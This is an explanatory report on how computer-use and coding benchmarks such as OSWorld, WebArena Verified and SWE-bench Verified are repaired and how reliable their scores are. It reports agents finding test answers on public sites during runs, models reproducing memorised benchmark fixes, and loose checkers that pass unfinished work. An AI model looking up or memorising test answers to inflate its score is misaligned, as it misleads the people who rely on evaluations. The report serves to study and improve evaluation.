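The best of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt would therefore solve about nine more tasks than average, which adds 2.5 percentage points to its score even though it is no better than the rest. The assumption of 72 uncertain tasks is plausible, since Agent S3 with GPT-5 had mixed results on about twice as many in its ten runs.

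If the agent had a lucky run, its score will probably fall when the developer repeats the test, exposing the mistake. A rerun won't expose it if the prompt's wording happens to suit nine of these particular tasks, because that advantage will disappear only on new ones.

Real settings can also differ by more than this. Du and colleagues tried three values for one coefficient in their training method and got overall scores of 35.6%, 37.1% and 39.8%. They had taken the best-scoring value from earlier work, but a developer who chose it by test score would have gained 2.7 points over the next best. Some of that gain might be specific to the benchmark. The usual way to check is to make all such choices on one set of tasks and use another set only once, at the end. The benchmark has only 361 tasks, so splitting them leaves few for either purpose.

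### Looking up answers during a test

Dong and colleagues use the term search-time contamination for cases where a model looks up test material during a run. When Cao and colleagues tested agents with web access on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the agents sometimes found the answers on public pages, including on Hugging Face. In response, the researchers blocked Hugging Face, GitHub, GitLab and the homework site Chegg.

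The same block would cover GitHub and Hugging Face, the most obvious places to find OSWorld's tasks. Blocking sites is harder on a desktop benchmark, because some tasks need the live web and a setup script may have to download files from a blocked site. If a benchmark hosts its own websites, Dong and colleagues recommend allowing access only to those. For tests on the live web, where finding information is part of the job, they suggest dating the tasks and the correct answers instead.

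They also describe two risks for companies that test agents on private tasks. The agent may be able to look up the answers in an internal search index, or the company may later train a model on its own evaluation logs, which would put the test in the training data even if it had never left the company.

Looking up test material during a run is probably the easiest route to detect, because it leaves traces. Reviewers can search the trajectory for visits to the benchmark's pages. If the agent can run code, they also need a record of network traffic, because a one-line script can download a file without showing anything on the screen.

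### Detecting contamination in training

Developers can search their training data for long passages that also occur in a test. Some benchmarks make this easier by including a canary string, a unique piece of text that marks a file to be left out of training. The search requires access to the training data and works best when the solution is a fixed piece of text.

Trajectories recorded for the same task can differ. One may open the Options dialog with the mouse and another with a keyboard shortcut. If the screen resolution differs, so do the coordinates of every click, and the screenshots won't match pixel for pixel. A search for identical passages could therefore miss both recordings. A looser search would also flag thousands of harmless recordings that open Tools and then Options.

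An outsider without the training data can check for leaked test material by asking the model for details it couldn't plausibly guess. On OSWorld, a task's ID or the exact contents of a reference file would be better choices than the menu route to the auto-save setting, which a model could have read in a manual. Even these questions might not reveal that a model had practised the tasks. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the model attempted each training task about 26 times on average but saw only the instruction, the screens and its own actions, so it could have become much better at a task without being able to recite anything from the task file.

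The third method compares a model's scores on tasks released before and after its training data ends. A model that does much better on the older tasks may have seen them, if the two groups are equally hard. This works when similar problems appear steadily over time, as in programming contests. OSWorld's tasks all came out together, and OSWorld 2.0 is not a comparable later batch because its tasks are far longer. The cutoff date is also less informative for agents, because a developer can train on existing tasks by reinforcement learning long after pretraining has ended.

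### The case of SWE-bench Verified

The best documented parallel is the programming benchmark SWE-bench. It gives a model a problem report and the code of an open-source Python project, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination.

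OpenAI re-examined 138 benchmark problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 82 (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49 of them, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. In another 26, the tests checked for functions that the description never mentioned. The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the best model at the time failed 19.1% of it, so little room was left for legitimate improvement.

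These faults also helped reveal the contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Because nobody could have guessed the requirement, it worked like an unintended canary string.

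OpenAI then checked for contamination more widely. It gave GPT-5 the ID, description, correct fix and tests for each problem, and 15 turns in which to get another model to reveal what it remembered. A judge model rated each answer, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models tested had memorised material from some problems:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one problem from a short piece of its description.
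- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function behind another fix and quoted a comment in the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a problem's description and the complete fix from little more than the ID.

OpenAI presents these as examples and doesn't say what share of the 500 problems each model had memorised. Its results therefore show that the models had seen some of the test, but not how many points this added to their scores.

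The human reviewers in 2024 could not have prevented this exposure. They judged whether each problem was clear and its tests fair, and nobody can tell from reading a problem whether a future model will have seen it. The problems came from public code that many developers use for training, and the fixes were public before SWE-bench existed. Making the set more reliable may have increased the exposure, since it became a standard benchmark that people discussed widely online. The reviewers also missed many of the faulty tests they were supposed to catch, although the engineers in 2026 had the advantage of knowing which problems a strong model kept failing and could study those closely.

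OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, which is also public. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

### What this means for frontier models on OSWorld

No study described here tests whether a frontier model has seen OSWorld's tasks. The models known to have trained on them are small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers disclosed it. OpenAI's investigation covered frontier models, but only on programming problems.

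It is plausible that all three models were exposed to OSWorld, because they had learned from public code repositories and OSWorld's task files are in one. But remembering a task file would probably help a model less than remembering a SWE-bench fix. It can pass a SWE-bench task by writing out the fix, whereas on OSWorld it still has to operate the programs or write code that produces the right result. Reinforcement learning on the tasks would help more than remembering the files, and asking a model about the files might not reveal that training.

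OSWorld may contain its own equivalents of `edit_only`, such as the unstated slide order in the slide-duplication task. A single correct guess would not be evidence that an agent had seen the test. But if an agent picked the accepted result on dozens of such tasks, much more often than people or other agents who hadn't seen them, its success would be hard to explain without some exposure to the test.

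## How a verified version of a benchmark is built

Before releasing OSWorld in April 2024, its developers spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks. Users still reported about 300 problems over the next fifteen months. Some had been there from the start, and others appeared as websites changed and dates in the tasks passed. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, had about ten people work on the repairs for two months and released the result, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025.

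Several of the 300 reports may concern the same task, and one fault, such as a missing font, can affect many tasks. The number of reports therefore doesn't show how many of the 369 tasks were broken.

When a task was faulty, the team changed the checker if it could and reworded the instruction only if it had to. It did this so that old and new scores would stay comparable, since an agent given the same instruction and start state still has the same task. The team also listed its checks and changes in a public spreadsheet.

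### From changed websites to slow-loading programs

Some OSWorld tasks use live websites, and their checkers may fail when the sites change. For example, Apple changed the parameters in the web address of its product comparison page, so an agent could open the right comparison and still fail because the checker was written for the old address. The team added a function that accepts approximate matches between addresses. On some other sites, the team stopped checking the page's HTML, which changes often, and checked the address instead. It also flagged the tasks most likely to break again.

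Other websites try to keep automated visitors out. An agent may get an error message or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for bots. The ticket seller SeatGeek was so well protected that the team replaced it with a similar site, Ticketek. For other sites, the team added proxy servers, which make the agent's traffic come from a different internet address.

Booking tasks can expire. One involved a reservation at Albion Basin, which had become unavailable, so the team changed the location to Diamond. The team also extended some booking windows from four months to at least eight and improved the functions that calculate dates relative to the day of the test.

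Some instructions were ambiguous. An agent working in GIMP, an image editor, can download a picture only if it is allowed to open a browser. Some tasks didn't say whether it was, so the agent couldn't know whether to fetch the picture or declare the task impossible. The team did change the wording of these tasks, adding restrictions such as "without launching separate web browser".

Many checkers rejected valid solutions. In one task, the agent must "change the first two paragraphs to double line spacing", and there is an empty line between them. An agent that selects both paragraphs at once also changes the empty line, while an agent that formats them one at a time does not. Both results are fine, but the checker accepted only one. The team fixed such cases by adding more reference solutions and giving full marks for matching any of them.

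Finally, some programs hadn't finished loading when the setup script started using them. One task asks the agent to paste a screenshot at the cursor's position in a document. To put the cursor on the ninth line, the script presses the down arrow eight times, a hundredth of a second apart. If LibreOffice Writer is still opening, the key presses have no effect and the cursor stays on the first line. The agent then fails even though it pastes the screenshot at the cursor as asked. The team rewrote the function that opens files so that the script waits until the file is open.

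The repairs also changed how much credit an agent gets for partial work. The checker for Word documents now gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. The e-book checker now averages several scores rather than multiplying them, so scores of 1, 1 and 0 give 0.67 where they used to give 0. A success rate on OSWorld-Verified can therefore include partial credit, and is not quite the share of tasks completed. For example, *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports a total of 337.71 out of 361 for one agent.

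### Shared machines and maintainer-run tests

XLANG Lab originally distributed OSWorld as virtual machine files that testers ran on their own computers, so scores could depend on how fast the computer was. In the summer of 2024, the lab added support for Docker, which let one server run 8 or 16 of the virtual machines at once. OSWorld-Verified moved to Amazon's cloud, where up to 50 virtual machines run in parallel, cutting a full test from more than ten hours to less than one. The move caused a new timing problem because LibreOffice took a minute to open the first time. The team fixed this by halving the size of the disk image and adjusting the disk speed.

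Even on standard machines, testers can change the test. A group that found a fault could fix its own copy and had little reason to tell the maintainers. According to XLANG Lab, some groups also modified tasks to get higher scores. Groups ended up running slightly different versions of OSWorld, which made their results hard to compare.

OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) discloses how OpenAI set up its tests of Computer-Using Agent (CUA), the company's first computer-use model. For OSWorld, OpenAI moved the dock, the bar of program icons, from the left side of the screen to the right because this slightly improved performance. It also allowed 200 steps and wrote a prompt with tips, including what to do if a task seemed impossible. For WebVoyager, which uses live websites, it removed 35 broken tasks and warned that other groups had removed different ones. These choices are reasonable,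 but they make it harder to compare CUA with agents that other companies tested differently.

Developers who want a place on the verified leaderboard now arrange for XLANG Lab to run their agent, so they no longer control the test environment and can't alter the tasks. They have to publish the agent's code and a report on how it works, but they can keep the underlying model private. Recordings sent in by trusted institutions offer less protection, because they can show whether an agent did the right tasks under the right limits but not whether the institution ran the test several times and sent in the best result.

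XLANG Lab also enters its own models in its public evaluation. *OpenCUA* (2025) describes a family of open models that the lab built with the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reports their scores from that evaluation. The paper's first two authors were also among the four students who reran existing agents for the launch of OSWorld-Verified. There is no sign that they favoured their own model, and outsiders can inspect the published recordings, but an independent group would be better placed to run the test.

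A common test environment doesn't equalize the agents' scaffolds and isn't meant to. *Towards Hyper Agents* reports 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified for the openJiuwen scaffold running Claude Opus 5, 3.3 points above the best score on the August leaderboard. Anthropic's own agent scored 83.4% with the same model and 100-step limit, and the researchers attribute the ten-point difference to the scaffold. The developers reported the 93.5% themselves and compare it with the leaderboard's official results.

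### How WebArena Verified replaced its checkers

WebArena is a benchmark of 812 browser tasks. It runs on private copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a discussion forum, the code-hosting site GitLab, a map and Wikipedia. The copies don't change, so WebArena avoids most of the trouble that OSWorld had with live sites. Its checkers had similar faults, though. Dong and colleagues found that 5 of the 23 failed WebArena runs they reviewed had actually completed the task. In one of them, the agent had correctly picked out the five posts that recommended a single book from a forum's top ten. (They found some wrongly rejected solutions on OSWorld-Verified too.)

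El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 812 WebArena tasks for *WebArena Verified*. XLANG Lab, describing its own repairs to OSWorld, writes mostly about faults that users had reported, although *OpenCUA* states that the OSWorld team verified every task. A full review is more likely to find faults that nobody has a reason to report, such as a checker that passes unfinished work.

The original WebArena checkers looked at the agent's answer, the web address or the content of a page. Many searched the answer for a particular piece of text. Such a search can be too loose, since "12" would also match "112". It can also be too strict about format. When OpenAI tested CUA on WebArena, it told the model in the prompt to write distances as "5km", without a space, and warned that an answer in the wrong format would get no reward.

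WebArena Verified replaced these checkers with two new ones. The first requires a structured answer with separate fields for the type of work, the outcome and the data, and converts the data to a standard form before comparing it. In an example from the project's documentation, ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, an agent counts a shop's monthly orders and abbreviates some months ("Jan", "Feb") but not others ("March", "April"). The checker converts them all to full names and accepts the answer.

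The second checker reads a log of the requests the browser sent to the website. If the task is to open the to-do list on GitLab, the checker looks for a request for that page. Testers can save the log and rescore the same run after another repair without starting the websites. Rescoring a saved run would be difficult on OSWorld, because many of its checkers inspect files on the virtual machine, and a recording of screens and actions doesn't contain those files.

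WebArena had also used language models to judge some of the answers. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains that these judgements could vary from run to run, so the project replaced them with exact comparisons, which meant rewriting some tasks. One task had asked for the main criticisms of a product, and the new version asks for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. The new answer is much easier to check, but the task is different and probably easier, because the agent no longer has to decide which criticisms are the main ones. Changes like this make new scores harder to compare with earlier ones, which is why XLANG Lab preferred to change the checker.

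The new request checker can miss correct work, because an agent may complete a task without sending the browser request it checks for. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes such an agent, which can use a website's programming interface instead of clicking on pages. The researchers therefore kept WebArena's original checkers for many tasks and combined them with the new instructions. Their results can be used to compare the agents in their study, but are not comparable with official WebArena Verified scores.

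Self-hosted websites can also become unavailable. *Web$hell* (2026) leaves out 23 of the 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia couldn't be downloaded.

To make such differences visible, each WebArena Verified result includes a version number and checksums, short codes that change whenever somebody edits the tasks or the checkers. The benchmark is still changing. El hattami and colleagues introduced a subset of 137 hard tasks to reduce testing costs, and ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026) now lists 258 tasks in that subset. OSWorld-Verified, by contrast, replaced the original files at the same web address, so the name "OSWorld" alone doesn't show which edition a group used.

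### Why the same repairs can raise one score and lower another

The paragraph-spacing repair turns some failures into passes, but in an example from ServiceNow, a new checker turns a pass into a failure. The agent was supposed to retrieve some data, but it misunderstood the task and only opened the page where the data is. The original checker passed this because it checked only the page.

The net effect depends on how good the agent is. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts in which the agent really completes the task. Let $f$ be the share of these that the checker wrongly fails, and $g$ the share of the other rollouts that it wrongly passes. The measured success rate is

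$$S = p(1-f) + (1-p)g.$$

With a perfect checker, the agent would score $p$. Removing all the checker's errors therefore changes the score by

$$p - S = pf - (1-p)g.$$

Suppose the checker wrongly fails 10% of good rollouts and wrongly passes 5% of bad ones, and both errors are then fixed. An agent that really completes 80% of the tasks gains 8 points from the wrong failures and loses 1 from the wrong passes, so its score rises by 7. An agent that completes only 20% gains 2 points and loses 4, so its score falls by 2. The score of an agent that completes one third of the tasks doesn't change. Stronger agents gain more because they have more correct solutions that could be wrongly failed and fewer failures that could be wrongly passed.

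The formula assumes that $f$ and $g$ are the same for every agent, which isn't quite realistic. An agent that edits files with code may produce unusual but valid results more often than one that uses the menus. Some faults also favor one agent over another. One OSWorld task was to set a custom background in the code editor VS Code, and the task's creators had marked it as impossible because the built-in settings don't allow it. An agent that gave up would have passed, while one that found an extension to do it would have failed.

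Repairing a task that nobody could complete raises $p$ itself. The repair can lower an agent's score only if that agent was wrongly marked as passing the broken version.

Most of the fixes that XLANG Lab published as examples make the checkers more lenient. The checkers now allow small differences in colour, ignore default fonts and currency signs, and accept more than one reference solution. This suggests that fixing the checkers raised most agents' scores, but the available comparisons are too rough to confirm it.

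### Agents with scores on both editions

*ComputerRL* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for computer-use agents, lists ten agents' scores on both the original OSWorld and OSWorld-Verified. The last column is the difference in percentage points.

| Agent | OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.7% | 43.9% | +13.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.0% | 35.8% | +7.8 |
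| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.4% | 45.8% | +4.4 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 24.6% | 27.1% | +2.5 |
| Jedi-7B with GPT-4o | 27.0% | 29.3% | +2.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 26.9% | 27.4% | +0.5 |
| ComputerRL with GLM-4-9B | 48.1% | 47.3% | −0.8 |
| ComputerRL with GLM-4.1V-9B | 48.9% | 48.0% | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8.8% | 5.0% | −3.8 |
| OpenAI's CUA | 38.1% | 31.3% | −6.8 |

Six scores rose and four fell. The weakest agent lost points, as the formula would predict, but the table doesn't separate the effect of the repairs from other differences between the runs. Those differences can be large. On OSWorld-Verified alone, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 31.2% with a limit of 15 steps and 43.9% with a limit of 50, according to Yutori's copy of the leaderboard. The step limit could therefore account for nearly all of its 13-point rise in the table.

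CUA's drop in score is equally hard to interpret. OpenAI had used its own prompt, the relocated dock and a limit of 200 steps. XLANG Lab ran the model with its own implementation, based partly on code from another of its projects. CUA scored 31.3% with 50 steps and averaged 30.5% over two runs with 100, so a shortage of steps probably doesn't explain the drop. The prompt, the implementation or the repairs might explain it.

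The two agents from the ComputerRL study may be the best comparison, because their developers reported scores on both editions and probably kept the settings similar. Both agents scored less than one point lower on the verified edition. The reported spreads in their original-edition scores were 1.0 and 0.5 points, so drops this small could easily be chance. The repairs seem to have made little difference overall for these agents.

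A proper comparison would run one agent on both editions with the same prompt, scaffold and step limit. Even with these controls, an agent tested today would score lower on the original edition than it would have in 2024, because tasks that worked then have since broken.

Scoring the same rollouts twice is more reliable. Gan, He and colleagues (2026) did this with a 165-task subset of WebArena in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. They ran GPT-5.5 in four settings, scored the runs with the original checkers, and then had people review every failure. The reviewers changed a failure to a success only if evidence showed that the agent had met all the requirements. This raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Because the agent's actions stayed the same, the whole increase came from correcting the checkers' mistakes.

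The corrections also affected comparisons between the settings. With a limit of 15 steps, GPT-5.5 originally passed 49 tasks both with and without written hints on how to use the websites. After the review, it had passed 61 with the hints and 58 without. When the step limit rose to 25, the original score without hints fell from 49 to 43, but the corrected score fell only from 58 to 57. The corrections did not reverse the order of the settings, and the differences between runs with and without hints were small enough to be due to chance.

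Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores. El hattami and colleagues also tightened loose checks, but they report only the effect on wrongly rejected answers, which fell by about 11% for the one baseline agent they evaluated. Testing one agent isn't enough to tell whether WebArena Verified changes how agents rank.

### Should ranked companies help repair the test?

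XLANG Lab thanks Moonshot AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Simular (the company behind Agent S) for reporting faults or helping to fix them. All five have agents on the leaderboard.

Help from companies that build agents is worth accepting because a company that tests its agents on OSWorld throughout development will find far more faults than a small university team, and it has the expertise to work out why a run failed. If it reports that a checker rejects a valid spreadsheet formula, fixing the checker helps every agent that uses the formula, including competitors' agents. XLANG Lab made the changes itself and published them, so other groups can object to them.

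The main problem is that companies have a reason to report only some faults. A developer will look closely when its agent is marked as failing a task it seems to have completed, but has little reason to investigate a pass. If the reports lead the maintainers to correct wrongly failed rollouts but not wrongly passed ones, each agent's score would rise by $pf$, with the strongest agents gaining the most. Companies will also tend to report valid solutions that their own agents use, while an unusual solution from a small group's agent may go unnoticed.

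The scores don't show that contributors benefited. Anthropic's models did better on the new edition and OpenAI's did worse, but these are the same uneven comparisons as before. As a simple safeguard, independent reviewers could check a random sample of passes as well as failures, without knowing which agent produced them. WebArena Verified comes closer to this in one respect, because it reviewed the whole benchmark and had guidance from two of WebArena's creators.

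A company's staff also learn in detail how the tasks work and what the checkers accept when they make the repairs. They could use this knowledge, perhaps unintentionally, when they choose a prompt or create training tasks. But the tasks and checkers are public, so any competitor could study them just as closely.

### Why verification is not a test for memorisation

A verified score is more trustworthy because the checker makes fewer mistakes and the test conditions are more uniform. But it doesn't show how the agent knew what to do. OSWorld-Verified has mostly the same tasks and start states as the original, and they are still public. An agent that had learned the original solutions could reuse nearly all of them. Developers can also train on the repaired tasks directly, as Du and colleagues did.

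Some of the repairs probably make memorised actions more reliable. The setup script now waits for documents to open, and official tests use standard cloud machines, so a replay agent's recorded clicks should miss less often.

A few repairs have the opposite effect. Clicks recorded on SeatGeek would be useless on Ticketek, and an agent that remembered the old booking location would now choose the wrong one. Unusually poor results on the changed tasks could in principle be a sign of memorisation, but the team tried to change as few tasks as possible. Most of those it changed had stopped working, so there may be no meaningful earlier score to compare with.

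The project also put more test material online. The repair log includes details of what the checkers accept, and Xie and colleagues host recordings of all verified runs on Hugging Face for other researchers to analyse.

For future benchmarks, XLANG Lab recommends constant monitoring for broken tasks, a larger maintenance budget and more simulated websites in place of live ones. Simulated websites would prevent most of the faults caused by redesigned pages, CAPTCHAs and expired bookings. They would also make the start state more predictable, which replay agents depend on. Live websites are one of the few parts of OSWorld that still change between runs, so replacing them with fixed copies will make a benchmark easier to maintain but also easier to memorise, unless its designers deliberately vary the content.

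## What a verified score still gets wrong

The July 2025 repairs left many faults in OSWorld. Epoch AI reviewed the repaired edition when the best score was just under 70%, and judged that about 10% of the tasks still had errors that made them invalid. One reviewer categorised every task, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. The published percentages take into account how often the two agreed.

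Epoch AI considers this a normal error rate for an AI benchmark. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) applied a checklist to ten benchmarks for AI agents. It found faults in the tasks of seven, and weaknesses in how seven judged success.

### Errors that survived the repairs

Some of OSWorld's remaining errors are simple mistakes. One task asks for the "medium price" in a table, with empty cells filled by the average. The answer key gives 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27, so an agent that calculates the price correctly probably fails.

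In another task, the checker is too strict. The user wants to see cars available at Boston's Logan airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The checker also requires the pickup and return times to be noon, which the instruction doesn't mention. An agent that leaves the times alone may pass or fail depending on the website's default times.

A checker can also be too loose. In one task, a user complains that the cells in a spreadsheet are too big and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The spreadsheet opens at 260%, and the checker tests only whether the zoom level has gone down. An agent that clicks the wrong end of the zoom bar and shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% still passes.

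A few instructions don't ask for any action. One user says that Chrome always opens on a website they don't want and asks, "What should I do?" An assistant might reasonably explain how to change the setting, but to pass the task, the agent has to change it. Another instruction is ambiguous because it refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that Epoch AI couldn't identify.

About 10% of the tasks depend on live data from the web, so they can become harder or impossible even if nobody edits them. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for next weekend. Its checker looks for certain elements at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's pages, so a redesign would make the task unsolvable.

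Epoch AI found that the maintainers had also kept editing the benchmark after the Verified release, changing about 10% of the instructions. This is very unusual for a test meant to stay fixed. Xie and colleagues ask testers to compare new results only with those from after the July 2025 upgrade, but this doesn't account for the later edits. Epoch AI also reports that the upgrade itself changed most of the instructions. That is hard to reconcile with XLANG Lab's policy of rewording a task only when it had to, unless many of the changes were very small.

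These groups of tasks may overlap, so they don't add up to 30% of the benchmark.

### Guessing what the user meant

Many other instructions are vague without being broken. In one, the agent has to align the first textbox to the right on one slide, to the centre on the next and to the left on a third. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. Two of the slides also have several textboxes in a single group, so it isn't clear what counts as the first.

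One of Epoch AI's two reviewers thought this task was hopelessly ambiguous, but the other guessed that the agent should align only the text in the top box of each group, which was what the checker tested for. The reviewers noticed that whoever knew more about making slides, images or code was less likely to find such a task hopelessly ambiguous.

Real users are often vague too, so guessing what they mean is a useful skill. But a person who wasn't sure could ask, while an agent in a benchmark usually has to commit to one reading. Epoch AI was surprised by how often this guess seemed to be by far the hardest part of the task. A model's score can therefore rise because it guesses better, even if it is no better at operating the programs.

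Epoch AI couldn't say how many tasks are ambiguous, but it suggests an upper limit of 28%, because people completed 72% of the original tasks. The true share could be higher, since the human testers may have guessed correctly on some ambiguous tasks.

### Commands in place of clicks

OSWorld scores are also an unreliable measure of skill with graphical interfaces, because about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal and another 30% can largely be scripted. In one of the terminal tasks, the agent must force-quit a frozen program "from the command line". In another, it must install a VS Code extension from a file, which takes a single command or a few clicks in a menu.

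Together, these two groups make up about 45% of the benchmark. If an agent's success rate on them rises by 22 percentage points, its overall score goes up by 10 points, even if it hasn't improved on the tasks that need a mouse.

The leaderboard's "coding action" column only partly shows whether an agent relied on code. In Yutori's copy, a "No" means that the agent had no separate channel for running code, but it could still open a terminal window and type commands. Epoch AI saw models do this, including one run in which Claude Sonnet 4 installed two Python packages to collect contact details from several documents into a table. Epoch AI didn't measure how common this was, and the leaderboard doesn't show how much of Claude Fable 5's 86.0% came from clicking.

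Some newer agents routinely use the command line. In the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), command-line actions make up 40.7% of the agent's actions on OSWorld-Verified. *CUA-Universe* (2026) tested its model on 244 OSWorld tasks with and without command-line access. The model solved 41 more tasks with access, a gain of about 17 percentage points.

The most direct test is in *WeaveBench* (2026), which ran two GPT-5.5 agents on OSWorld. One saw screenshots and used the mouse and keyboard. The other never saw the screen and worked through commands and code, controlling the browser through an automation interface.

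| Tasks | Without the screen | With the screen |
|---|---|---|
| GIMP (image editing) | 57.7% | 42.3% |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 89.4% | 82.6% |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 91.5% | 89.4% |
| Chrome | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| Several applications | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 78.3% | 87.0% |
| All tasks | 79.1% | 77.3% |

The overall difference is six or seven tasks, which could easily be chance. Differences within a single application are even less reliable. In GIMP, for example, 15 points is only about four tasks. The agents differed more clearly in effort. The one without the screen averaged 14.3 steps per task, and the other averaged 29.0.

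These scores aren't comparable with those on the leaderboard because the researchers didn't use OSWorld's checkers. They had GPT-5.5 inspect the machine and the agent's actions, and then reviewed its reasoning themselves. This judge was sometimes unfair to the agent with the screen. On impossible tasks, it could miss a refusal visible only in the screenshots.

Unlike the replay agent, the agent without the screen did solve the tasks, reading files and web pages and adapting to what it found. The experiment shows that a model can get a high OSWorld score with almost no graphical skill. The agent that used the screen did about as well, so the result doesn't mean that models lack this skill.

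*OpenComputer* (2026) compares command-line and visual interaction on 343 tasks that a command line can handle, taken from a different benchmark. The researchers concluded that visual interaction was still useful for many of them, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an average of 622 seconds per task with the mouse and keyboard, compared with 141 seconds with a command line.

A company that wants an agent for a program that has no command line and keeps its data on a remote server can learn little from an OSWorld score obtained largely through scripts. Using a terminal is still a legitimate way to use a computer, and many users won't care how the agent edited their spreadsheet.

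### An audit of 150 failed runs

Epoch AI examined the tasks, but in July 2026 Dong and colleagues checked how often a "fail" verdict was wrong by looking at what agents had done.

They took 20 failed runs from each of three agents on OSWorld-Verified, spread across the applications, and added 98 failed runs from four web benchmarks. They set aside eight runs to test their instructions for reviewers, which left 150, including 57 from OSWorld.

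GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet independently reviewed the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots from every run. Each model assigned the run one of four labels: the agent had really failed, the checker had rejected a valid result, the task was broken, or the case was unclear. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers: all 74 on which the models had disagreed in some way, and 30 on which they had agreed. For the other 46, the researchers relied on the models' shared verdict.

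Overall, 23 of the 150 fail verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the checker rejected a valid result, and in seven the task was broken. On OSWorld, 10 of the 57 verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. In eight of these, the checker rejected a valid solution that its rules didn't cover, and the other two runs failed because of a broken task. For example, one task is to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery.

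The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is wide, from 10.4% to 22.0%. The same method gives about 10% to 29% for OSWorld alone. Spreading the sample across applications also gives those with fewer tasks more weight than they have in the benchmark.

The measured error rate also depends on who reviews the runs. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, Claude considered 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group 13.5% each, and the other human group 20.2%. These runs were harder to judge than average because they included every disagreement between the models. When the researchers removed the screenshots, the models found only about 60% as many wrongly rejected results, so a review based on text logs alone would probably miss many of them.

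### Wrong passes

Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so they did not measure how often OSWorld passes an agent that hasn't done the task. These false passes could offset some or all of the points that agents lose when OSWorld wrongly fails them.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reviewed every run that the OSWorld-Verified checkers had passed and found no wrong passes. Two people then reviewed the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs that the checkers had failed. One found 37 runs wrongly marked as failures and the other found 35, with 34 in common.

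This is consistent with Epoch AI's findings about loose checkers, because a loose checker produces a wrong pass only when an agent makes a mistake that the checker misses. The zoom checker would pass an agent that shrinks the spreadsheet to 10%, but most agents probably zoom out by a sensible amount and deserve to pass. Wrong passes therefore seem to be rare for some agents, but *WeaveBench* found cases in GIMP where OSWorld's checkers accepted supposedly edited images that were identical to the originals.

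Tests that accept wrong or incomplete work are easier to find in programming benchmarks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified still had tests that accepted wrong fixes a year after the benchmark's release. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar problem in SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. Engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of its problems was weak tests that let incomplete work pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken in some way, and has withdrawn its recommendation. Audits have also found that agents can get high scores on some benchmarks without doing the tasks.

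### How much this matters near the top of the scale

Suppose an agent has a reported score of 60% on OSWorld. It has failed 40% of the tasks, and if 17.5% of those verdicts are wrong, the number of points affected is

$$40 \times 0.175 = 7.$$

Eight of the ten wrong verdicts in the audit rejected valid solutions, and the other two were due to broken tasks. If the 7 points split the same way, the agent would gain about 5.6 points for tasks it had solved, and 1.4 points' worth of tasks would drop out of the test. Its corrected score would be $65.6/98.6$, or about 66.5%. Given the audit's margin of error, the number of points affected could be from about 4 to 12.

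Broken tasks matter more as agents improve. If a share $u$ of the tasks is unsolvable and an agent's reported success rate is $S$, the share of its failures caused by those tasks is

$$\frac{u}{1-S}.$$

The table shows the result if 5% of tasks are unsolvable and the checker makes no other mistakes.

| Reported success rate | Failed tasks | Share of failures caused by the test |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 12.5% |
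| 80% | 20% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 95% | 5% | 100% |

When an agent scores 90%, half of its failures come from faults in the test. At 95%, it has solved every task it could, and its score can rise further only if faulty tasks are repaired or failed attempts are wrongly marked as passes.

Unsolvable tasks also hide differences between strong agents. On the August leaderboard, Intelligence-Indeed Agent failed 9.8% of tasks and Claude Fable 5 failed 14.0%, so the leader seems to fail 30% less often. If 5% of the tasks were unsolvable, the two agents would really have failed on 4.8% and 9.0%, and the leader would fail 47% less often. (The gap is about 15 tasks and each agent ran only once, so some of it may be chance.)

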